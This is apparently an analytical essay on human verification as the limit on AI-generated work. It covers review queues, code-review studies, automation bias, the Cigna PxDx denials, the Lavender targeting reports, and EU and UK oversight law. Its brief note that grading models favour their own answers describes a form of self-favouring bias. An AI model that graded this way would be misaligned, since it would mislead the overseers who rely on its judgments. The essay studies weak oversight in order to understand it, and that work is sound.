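An increase from 8 items a day to 9.5 is only 19% more work, but it makes each item take four times as long, including the wait. The delay comes from the random timing. If items arrived at exactly equal intervals and each took exactly a tenth of a day, nothing would wait, even at 9.5 a day. In practice the reviewer has nothing to do on some mornings and several items at once on others, and the idle time is lost. The busier the reviewer, the fewer quiet periods there are to catch up in. At 12 items a day, items arrive faster than the reviewer can check them, and the backlog grows by about two a day, reaching about 40 after 20 working days.

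A small increase in review speed helps for the same reason. If 9.5 items arrive each day and the reviewer goes from handling 10 a day to 12, the average time falls from two days to less than half a day.

Rejected work makes the queue longer, since every new attempt needs another review. If the model succeeds on 39% of attempts and retries until it succeeds, each finished task takes an average of 2.6 reviews. Our reviewer's 10 reviews a day are enough for only 3.9 finished tasks. If a manager sends four new tasks a day, the queue will keep growing.

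The queue can also cancel the time saved on each task. In this model, W equals the average review time divided by the share of the day the reviewer has free. If a reviewer of GDPval documents is busy 80% of the time, the average document takes 109/0.2, or 545 working minutes, to come out of review. An expert who started the task at once could have finished it in 404 minutes. The two times are equal when the reviewer is busy about 73% of the time. The firm may still prefer the AI system, because it uses less expert labour and an expert might not be free to start at once. But a customer could wait longer for a document than before, even though the model wrote it in under five minutes.

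Real queues differ from this model. Reviewers can put urgent items first, several reviewers can share a queue, and agents often deliver a night's work all at once. Reviewers under pressure can also shorten the queue by checking less carefully, which would count as faster checking in the formula.

### Verification as the scarce input

The economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue in "Some Simple Economics of AGI" that checking will limit what AI adds to the economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can work with broad autonomy across many tasks.) According to Murray's article *Seeing real value from AI*, from the MIT Sloan School of Management, they argue that AI lowers the cost of producing work more than the cost of judging it. Judging depends on people's time and experience, and neither grows as fast as the output. When one input becomes plentiful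 and another stays scarce, the scarce one limits production and earns most of the return. Catalini expects the most successful companies to be those that understand the risks of AI output well enough to accept liability for it.

In GDPval, running GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per task, while an expert's review cost $86 at median wages. The model accounted for less than 1% of the combined cost, so even a free model would hardly have lowered the cost of a checked document.

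Catalini, Hui and Wu also expect the supply of good reviewers to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing it, usually in junior jobs, and AI is taking over many junior tasks. Experienced staff also produce the data that companies use to train AI to replace them. The economists warn that if firms respond to the shortage by using unchecked work, output will grow much faster than its real value and hidden errors will accumulate. They recommend that firms automate only as fast as they can verify the results.

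This conclusion assumes that people will keep doing the checking, but AI systems can check things too. OpenAI's finance team used its Codex agent to review 24,771 tax forms (71,637 pages) and finished two weeks earlier than the year before. OpenAI reported this itself and didn't say how many errors the agent missed. If models become as good at checking as they are at writing, checking will also become quick, and people's time will no longer be the limit.

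GDPval itself provides some evidence for this. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to do the graders' job, and it agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Because the model comes that close at a small fraction of the cost, it is a serious alternative to experts for routine comparisons. But random choices between two documents would match an expert's about half the time if there were no ties, so the gap between 66% and 71% is larger than it first appears. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider their grader a full substitute for experts, and they note that models tend to favour their own answers.

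Catalini, Hui and Wu call using AI to check AI a "tempting shortcut", because two systems that share assumptions may make the same mistakes. If three checking models each miss 20% of errors, and their misses are independent, an error gets past all three only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If all three miss the same errors, 20% still get through, and adding more such checkers would not help. We can't tell which case is closer to the truth from the grader's average agreement with experts. We would have to compare the errors the writing model makes with the ones the checking model misses.

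Firms can also decide that some work doesn't need checking. Suppose a share b of outputs are bad, each bad output that gets through costs the firm L dollars, and a review catches every one. An $86 review is then worth paying for only if b × L is more than $86. Experts rated about 18% of GPT-5's outputs bad or catastrophic, so review would be worthwhile when a bad output costs more than about $490. If only 1% were bad, that threshold would rise to $8,600. A firm using a model that good could stop reviewing most routine documents, and the ceiling of 3.7 would no longer apply to them.

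I think this is the weakest point in the claim that verification will be scarce everywhere. Verification seems likely to stay scarce where mistakes do serious harm, such as in medicine or security, and to matter much less for an internal memo. But a firm can only decide how much to check if it knows how often the model is wrong and how much harm the errors do. To learn that, it needs experts to check some of the work, and to keep checking as the model and its tasks change.

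## Code review as AI-written code increases

Programmers usually leave a much fuller record of how they check each other's work than people who review office reports. Most teams keep their code in a repository (a shared store that saves every version) on a site such as GitHub. For each pull request, or proposed change, the site records who opened it, which lines changed, any comments, and who approved it and when. It also shows whether the team merged the change into the shared code and whether someone later reverted (undid) it. Researchers can therefore follow thousands of reviews over several years without relying on anyone's memory.

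Code review records show that a person approved a change, but not whether that person read it. They also don't capture much of the AI use, because a programmer can have a model write the code and then submit it under their own name.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company put no limit on their use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's internal records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

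The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Output hardly changed when the email went out. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more, so the company only reached its target in the tenth month. The gain was much larger in newer repositories (44%) than in those from before 2022 (12%, which could be chance). This fits METR's finding that AI slowed experienced developers on large, mature projects.

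AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. He and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.46 times when they compared developers only with coworkers in the same month, which removes anything that affected the whole company. Their estimates of the average effect of adopting AI range from 14% to 42%, depending on the method, and the two lowest are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so people don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, even though a public target gave them a reason to. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in the number of pull requests. Reviewers were getting more changes, and larger ones.

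### Where the extra code went

The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, partly because it had more developers. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. In the simple queue described earlier, a reviewer who had been busy more than half the time would have fallen further behind every day.

The company avoided this by having people review a smaller share of the code. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with at least one written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%. In most of the other human reviews, someone approved the change without writing anything.

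The table converts these shares into numbers of pull requests, starting from 100 in early 2025. The figures are approximate because they are based on the assumption that the shares and the total volume have the same starting point.

| What people did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it silently | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
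| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

The number of reviews with written comments rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Each person seems to have a fixed capacity for review. Of the 210 additional pull requests in the table, only 26 got a written comment from a reviewer, and the number that nobody reviewed rose ninefold.

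It seems unlikely that reviewers read twice as many changes with the same care and found less to comment on, since the changes were also getting larger. An approval without comments can still follow a careful reading, especially of a small change with nothing wrong in it.

### Longer waits and steady merge rates

Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging or closing than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also drew about 9% more comments from people, but went through no more rounds of revision. He and colleagues take this to mean that reviewers had more to discuss, not that authors had more to fix. The labelled pull requests may also have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture.

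Late in the study, the company began letting an AI reviewer approve some changes automatically, which shortened the wait for many of them. The delay for changes that a person reviewed properly may therefore be more than 20%.

The company's overall speed is misleading for the same reason. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took more than about 66 hours from the first saved change to merging, but that figure then fell. Among pull requests with written human comments, the slowest tenth took more than 63 hours before the increase, more than 114 at the peak, and still more than about 73 in 2026. The company became faster because it sent fewer changes through detailed review, which never returned to its earlier speed.

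The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, whereas one might expect it to rise if less human review let more bad code through. The merge rate stayed fairly steady, drifting from 91% to 85%. These figures indicate only that the code did not suddenly start failing on a large scale.

The merge rate and the revert share are weak evidence of anything more. A merge rate shows how often reviewers approve pull requests, so it would look the same if they stopped reading and approved everything. The revert share fell even though reverts increased, because total pull requests grew faster. The study estimates that AI use raised each developer's reverts to 1.4 times their earlier number and total pull requests to 1.8 times. AI-labelled pull requests were less likely to be reverts, but that only shows what developers used AI to write, not how often they had to undo AI-written code.

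Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier number, growing faster than pull requests overall. He and colleagues had no access to the company's list of reported bugs, so they can't tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones. In the week after an AI-labelled change, the developer who made it was about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix than after other changes, but also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature, so these developers seem to have been busier in general. This comparison misses any fault that a colleague fixed or that nobody noticed within two weeks. A security hole or a design that makes later changes harder could easily go unnoticed for longer.

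Flat revert rates could also mean that human review had been catching few serious faults, in which case reducing it would do little harm. The study can't distinguish this from damage that builds up slowly. It also covers a single company with generous budgets and many new repositories, so He and colleagues regard the gain in output as an upper limit, not as typical.

### Open-source projects

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project by opening a pull request, and the project's maintainers, often volunteers, decide whether to accept it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. About 61% had no recorded review, another 23% were reviewed only by other AI agents, and a person visibly took part in reviewing the remaining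 16%.

Much of this reflects which repositories the agents were working in, rather than maintainers accepting AI-written code without review. When Duma and colleagues looked only at repositories for which they also had human-written pull requests, 29% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of the human-written ones. A person took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones.

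About a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with fewer than 2% on human-written pull requests. Someone who tells an agent to try again may have studied the code closely or may only have seen that a test failed, and these cases can't be distinguished by counting comments.

The study also counts a silent approval as no review. By that rule, 61 of every 100 pull requests at the company in the previous example would count as unreviewed even before its output grew, although someone had approved 50 of those 61. A high share of "unreviewed" code is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether silent approvals were counted as reviews.

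*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) extended the same dataset and got a very different result. It separated pull requests opened by an agent's own account from those opened by a person who had worked with an agent. Of the merged pull requests from agents' accounts, 98% had a comment or review from a person. When people had worked with an agent, 79.0% of their merged pull requests had no comment or review from anyone else, compared with 19.8% of those written without an agent. Duma and colleagues did not separate the two kinds and counted only comments, which may explain much of the disagreement.

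Contributors with no earlier code in the project wrote 67.5% of the pull requests that people made with agents, compared with 61.0% of the human-only ones. Projects usually review newcomers' work most closely, but they seem to have reviewed newcomers' AI-assisted changes least. By the counts in the paper's table, 87% of the merged AI-assisted changes from newcomers had no outside comment or review (the abstract gives about 80%). Projects merged them in just over four hours on average, compared with 3.7 days for newcomers' changes without AI.

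Gao and colleagues suspect that people use agents for easy jobs, but they didn't analyse the reasons. Some of these newcomers may also have had ties to the project already. The researchers measured who owned code just before each project's first AI-assisted pull request, so a company employee who joined the project a month later would count as owning no code, as would a regular contributor using a second username. Merging within four hours is at least as consistent with staff who can approve their own work as with unknown volunteers. Only about 1,800 people wrote the AI-assisted changes, compared with 24,000 for the rest, so a few very active contributors could have a large effect on the averages.

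When people do discuss an agent's code, they go back and forth slightly more. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, each attached to a block of changed code. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments when an agent had written the code than when a person had. This is close to the 9% increase in comments at the company that doubled its output.

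Only 6,519 of these conversations (2.3%) were human reviews of an agent's code, and the data exclude changes that nobody commented on. So the result is compatible with most AI-written code getting little attention. Zhong and colleagues also counted code as AI-written only if an agent's account had opened the pull request. The human group therefore includes code that people wrote with AI and submitted themselves, which could make the two groups look more alike than they are.

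The time a review takes also depends on what comes with the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Most did not reject AI-written pull requests on principle. They were more willing to review one if it had a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, testing beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and look after the code later. Without these, the reviewer has to work out the purpose of the change and test it, which the author would once have done. Rahman and colleagues call this leftover work "reviewability debt". The survey relies on what reviewers say they do, and they may be less strict in practice when many pull requests are waiting.

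### AI research code

AI developers have a particular reason to care about code review, because a fault in the code that trains a model can carry over into the model. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) counted reviews in 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026.

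In June 2026, people reviewed 78.8% of merged pull requests with no sign of AI use and 71.2% of those with some sign of it. These percentages count every pull request equally, so the busiest repositories affect them most. When Bodkin and colleagues gave each repository a weight based on its number of core contributors, the shares were 78.2% and 78.1%. The gap therefore seems to come from a few repositories with very many pull requests, rather than from people generally reviewing AI-written code less. Some of the code with no sign of AI use will also have been written by AI, because many tools leave no trace.

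Review was far less common for the 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, less than 30% from February 2026 onwards, and 19.8% in June. In the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter of the study, the June figure was 43.6%. Bodkin and colleagues chose the accounts by volume alone and did not check whether they used AI. Some probably belong to people running large numbers of agents, as the researchers' name for them, "fleet operators", suggests.

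These accounts now matter more because their share of merged pull requests rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. By the paper's monthly counts, added up across all three groups, people reviewed 76% of merged changes in early 2024 and 69% in the second quarter of 2026. But in the 332 continuously active repositories, the share reviewed by people rose from 76% to 78%. The overall decline comes from repositories that were new or little used in 2024, and many of those may never have had a strong habit of review.

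Reviewers also left fewer comments per line. For changes with no sign of AI use, comments per thousand lines fell from 3.96 to 1.82, and for AI-assisted changes the figure was 1.44 by June 2026. Most of this drop happened because changes got longer. The average reviewed change without visible AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the comments on it fell only from about 1.4 to 1.1. AI-assisted changes also got about 1.1 comments each. The line counts include software-generated files that nobody needs to read, so the amount of code per comment has probably grown less than these figures suggest.

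Neither an approval nor a comment proves that anyone understands the code. Bodkin and colleagues propose that AI companies test understanding directly through comprehension audits. An independent expert would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. At short notice, the people responsible for it would have to explain its design, code and results without an AI system's help, much as a student defends a thesis. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they could show they understood it.

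The auditors would examine only a sample. If a share f of a company's work would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A 99% chance takes 17 audits when f is 25% and 90 audits when f is 5%. No AI company has tried the scheme yet, and the grading rules are still immature. Each audit also needs an expert who has studied the work closely, so a company short of good reviewers may also have trouble finding auditors.

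### More code, few more releases

The number of finished software products has grown much less than the amount of code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, with data on when each one started using AI tools. They matched each developer with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

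| What was counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which every stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other, at 0.25. That is low. If both inputs had equal weight, a single stage would produce

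Y = (½X⁻³ + ½L⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the code coming in and L is human effort, both starting at 1. (An elasticity of 0.25 gives the exponent of −3, and the equal weights are for illustration.) Doubling X while L stays the same would raise Y by only 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%, and the losses add up over several stages.

Human effort in this model includes review, testing, combining changes and deciding what to release. Demirer and colleagues worked out the elasticity from the shrinking effects themselves, so it describes the gap but doesn't show which of these activities causes it.

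Code review can't explain the largest drop in the table, from 17.3 to 2.5. Colleagues normally see code only once there is a pull request, and the multiple has already fallen to 2.5 by then. Much of that drop may just be due to wordier code. Review could still explain some of the later fall from 2.5 to 1.3.

The company that doubled its output provides a rough estimate of review's effect. Its merge rate fell from 91% to 85%. If the GitHub developers' merge rate had fallen in the same proportion, their merged changes would have risen to 2.3 times the earlier level instead of 2.5, which is still far above 1.3. A delay of some hours or days per change also wouldn't greatly reduce the number of releases over several months. On these figures, review accounts for only a small part of the gap.

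But that company kept merging code because it gave up so much human review. Its pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while its reviews with written comments grew to only about 1.7 times. If it had required a written comment on every change, most of the additional code would still have been waiting. Unless a team finds more reviewers or a faster way to check code, more human review therefore means a larger gap between code and releases.

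Releases are also an imperfect measure of finished work. Many teams release on a fixed schedule, so faster programming makes each release larger, not more frequent. If pull requests rose to 2.5 times their earlier level and releases to 1.3 times, the average release contained nearly twice as many pull requests as before. Some of the gap between the two increases may be real progress that a count of releases misses.

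Usage data suggest that much of the new software reaches almost no one. Demirer and colleagues looked at the Apple and Google app stores, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a software download site. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 on all of them except SourceForge, where it hardly changed. People's total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four, and a growing share of the apps found almost no users. The apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Slow code review doesn't explain the low use, because these apps had already been released.

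## Reviewers who have seconds for each decision

In some jobs, reviewers have too little time for the careful reading that may precede a silent approval on GitHub. Internal documents from a US health insurer show an average of 1.2 seconds per refused claim, and an Israeli intelligence officer described spending about 20 seconds on each proposed bombing target. At the average reading speed of 238 words a minute, a person reads fewer than five words in 1.2 seconds and about 79 in 20 seconds. A person signed off the decisions in both cases, so formally there was human review.

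It is hard to tell from approvals alone whether review works. If a system is right in 90 cases out of 100, a reviewer who approves everything is also right 90 times, and so is one who reads every file closely but misses all ten errors. The only way to tell is to measure how many of the system's errors the reviewer catches, and few organisations do.

### Why people accept wrong answers

Psychologists describe two ways people fail to check a machine. Complacency means watching it too little to notice a fault, and automation bias means tending to accept its answer without enough checking. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, traces both largely to attention. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. It affects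 experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an experiment that shows how competing tasks affect monitoring. Participants in a flight simulation had to steer, manage fuel and monitor an automated system that dealt with engine faults. When the system's reliability stayed constant, they noticed only about a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability kept changing, they noticed about four fifths. People who only had to watch the engine display caught nearly all of them, so the faults were easy enough to see. A reviewer who checks a steady, mostly reliable system between other duties is in much the same position as the participants who noticed only a third.

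Wrong advice seems to do more damage than missing advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues gave people an aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated control system. The aid worked perfectly for several trials and then failed without warning. Accuracy fell much further in the group that then got wrong advice than in the group that got none. Professionals make such errors too. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time, even though they had the information they needed to catch the machine's mistake.

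A better system can make its remaining errors harder to catch, because people miss more of what they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar gap among radiologists reading mammograms. They missed 12% of the cancers when half the test images showed cancer, and 30% when the test images came up during ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

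Other experiments give conflicting evidence about the cause. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, almost removed the effect by letting people take back their last answer. This suggests that people had got used to pressing the "nothing there" key and often knew at once that they had pressed it wrongly. But when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) let people correct their answers in searches of images like airport baggage scans, people still missed many of the rare targets. All these studies concern visual search, so the percentages may not apply to reading a contract or an insurance file.

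Objecting is also less rewarding when errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a careful reviewer catches 7 of them but also wrongly objects to 5% of the good ones. The reviewer will raise about 57 objections, of which about 50 will be mistaken. A manager who looks only at the objections could easily conclude that the reviewer is wasting time.

The evidence on time pressure is more mixed. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, with and without AI advice. The advice improved their results overall, but in 7% of cases it led them to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, but it did seem to make people rely more heavily on the bad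 advice, so their estimates got worse. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues used logic puzzles and found that the effect of time pressure depended on the form of the advice and on how much each person tended to over-rely on AI.

More time does not prevent automation bias either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases for half the doctors. These doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the rest, although they had more than 12 minutes per case and had taken a course on using AI. Time seems necessary for meaningful review but not sufficient.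 None of these experiments had people approve thousands of cases in a row, as some reviewers do at work.

### Cigna's bulk denials

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, uses a process called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis") to handle claims for some cheap tests and treatments. Software compares the codes on a doctor's bill with Cigna's list of the diagnoses that justify each test or treatment, and pays the claim if they match. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to decide on claims.

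In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents that these doctors had refused over 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor had refused 121,000 claims in that time. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 refusals took 10 seconds, or 0.2 seconds each. Former staff said the doctors never opened the patients' files.

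At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. For another type of decision, whether to approve a treatment in advance, Cigna's target in early 2022 was four minutes, according to a later ProPublica article republished by the doctors' group PNHP. At that rate, the 300,000 refusals would have taken 20,000 hours, enough to occupy about 60 doctors full-time for the two months. Some medical directors complained that they could not do a good job in four minutes.

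The reviews were short partly because the process only made financial sense if doctors spent almost no time on it. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the development of PxDx, told ProPublica that Cigna used to pay cheap claims because a proper review cost more than the bill. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Former executives said that processing a refusal in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, which would have wiped out the saving.

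Cigna replied that the story was full of errors. It said that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, that 94% of the claims are paid automatically, and that patients have already been treated before the review. If the 94% also applied to the two months in ProPublica's documents, the 300,000 refusals were 6% of about five million claims. Cigna called it "incorrect" that its doctors reject claims without examining them. According to *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, in Becker's, the company says that a doctor reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time. That number matches the former doctor's account, so the dispute is about whether doctors examine the claims in each batch.

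Cigna also says that PxDx involves no AI, machine learning or algorithms. The denial of AI and machine learning fits everything that former staff have said about the software, which follows a list that people wrote. The denial of algorithms is harder to accept, because a fixed procedure for comparing codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. The case shows that even a simple rule can produce decisions faster than people can review them, but it isn't evidence about AI errors.

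Some refusals were wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and when he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found that the test was necessary. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal, so we can't tell from appeals how many of the other refusals were mistaken.

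Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports a ruling of 31 March 2025 that let part of the case go ahead. The patients' insurance plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that its PxDx algorithm met this condition because Cigna's doctors operated it. Judge Dale Drozd rejected the argument, writing that the plan's wording did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

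At that stage a judge decides only whether the patients have made a plausible claim, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. Drozd also dismissed several claims. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) reports that three of the patients had to drop out because Cigna provided evidence that PxDx had never handled their claims. In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They proposed 29 October as the deadline for the plaintiffs to apply to represent a wider class of patients. The schedule puts the trial in November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

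Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped PxDx's output would find it difficult to comply with state law. In July 2023 California's insurance department was coordinating a multistate investigation of the software, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023).

### Lavender and the selection of targets in Gaza

*Lavender* (Abraham, April 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, described how the Israeli military chose people to bomb in the first weeks of the war in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

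Unlike PxDx, Lavender appears to use machine learning. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, two researchers who have written about its legality, explain that it uses data on known members of armed groups to give everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resemble those members. The military sets a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a potential target. Lowering the threshold immediately gives the same reviewers more names to check.

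One officer told +972 that they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. According to the same passage, quoted in Longreads (2024), the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence behind the machine's choices. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks would take a little over 200 hours.

This check could catch few of the likely errors. The officers said an internal assessment had found that about one in ten identifications was wrong. Nobody outside the military has audited that figure, but if it held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives two examples from the investigation, a man with the same name as a Hamas member and someone who had inherited a phone number. Confirming that the target was male would catch neither mistake. An officer would have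 needed to look at the intelligence behind the score, which takes longer than 20 seconds.

The Israeli military disputes this account. The Conversation reports its statement that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. In June 2024 the military added that Lavender is a database for organising and cross-referencing intelligence, and that being listed in it is not enough to make someone a lawful target. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) reports this explanation and the military's statement that its data tools do not order strikes or select targets on their own.

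The accounts contradict each other on what the army required, and records of individual approvals would best settle it. The 20-second figure is one officer's description of a personal habit, though some later reports treat it as a measured average. But another officer told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation. The military's own production figures make this easier to believe. Aviv Kochavi, a former military chief, said that a different system, Habsora (the Gospel in English), produced 100 targets in a single day in 2021, compared with about 50 a year previously. These targets were proposals, and the number of strikes did not grow by the same factor.

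No court or official inquiry appears to have made a finding on Lavender itself. In June 2026 a UN commission of inquiry accused Israel of deliberately shooting children in Gaza and repeated its earlier accusation of genocide. Israel called the report a "libelous sham". The Los Angeles Times' *Independent U.N.-commissioned experts accuse Israel of targeting Gaza children, repeat genocide claim* (2026) describes findings about snipers and drones, not target lists. *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, from the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber, cites a newer +972 investigation, which found that the Israeli military had examined about 150 cases by August 2026 and that no senior officer had been put on trial.

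### What the law asks of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

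These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 14 probably would not cover either of the two disputed systems, even if they operated in the EU. The Act exempts AI used solely for military purposes and does not count software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote.

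Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article applies whether or not the system uses AI, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. The European regulators' *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018) say that a company cannot avoid the rule by adding a person who approves everything. They say that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

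The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score to decide whether to offer a contract. Article 22 can therefore still apply when a bank employee signs the refusal.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. It treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about which cases count as meaningful involvement. The Act permits more automated decisions than the old rule did, but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health records. People must be able to contest a significant automated decision and have a person look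 at it.

None of these laws sets a minimum time per decision or a maximum number of decisions per day. Article 14 comes closest to a staffing rule. It generally requires two competent people to confirm a match by a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it.

A fixed minimum review time would be hard to set, because ten seconds may be enough to compare two dates, while a disputed diagnosis may take an hour. A reviewer could also meet the minimum by leaving the file open, so a long review wouldn't prove that the review was meaningful. But a record of review times could show that a review was too short to be meaningful, since nobody can consider all the relevant data in a medical file in 1.2 seconds.

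### Responsibility without time or authority

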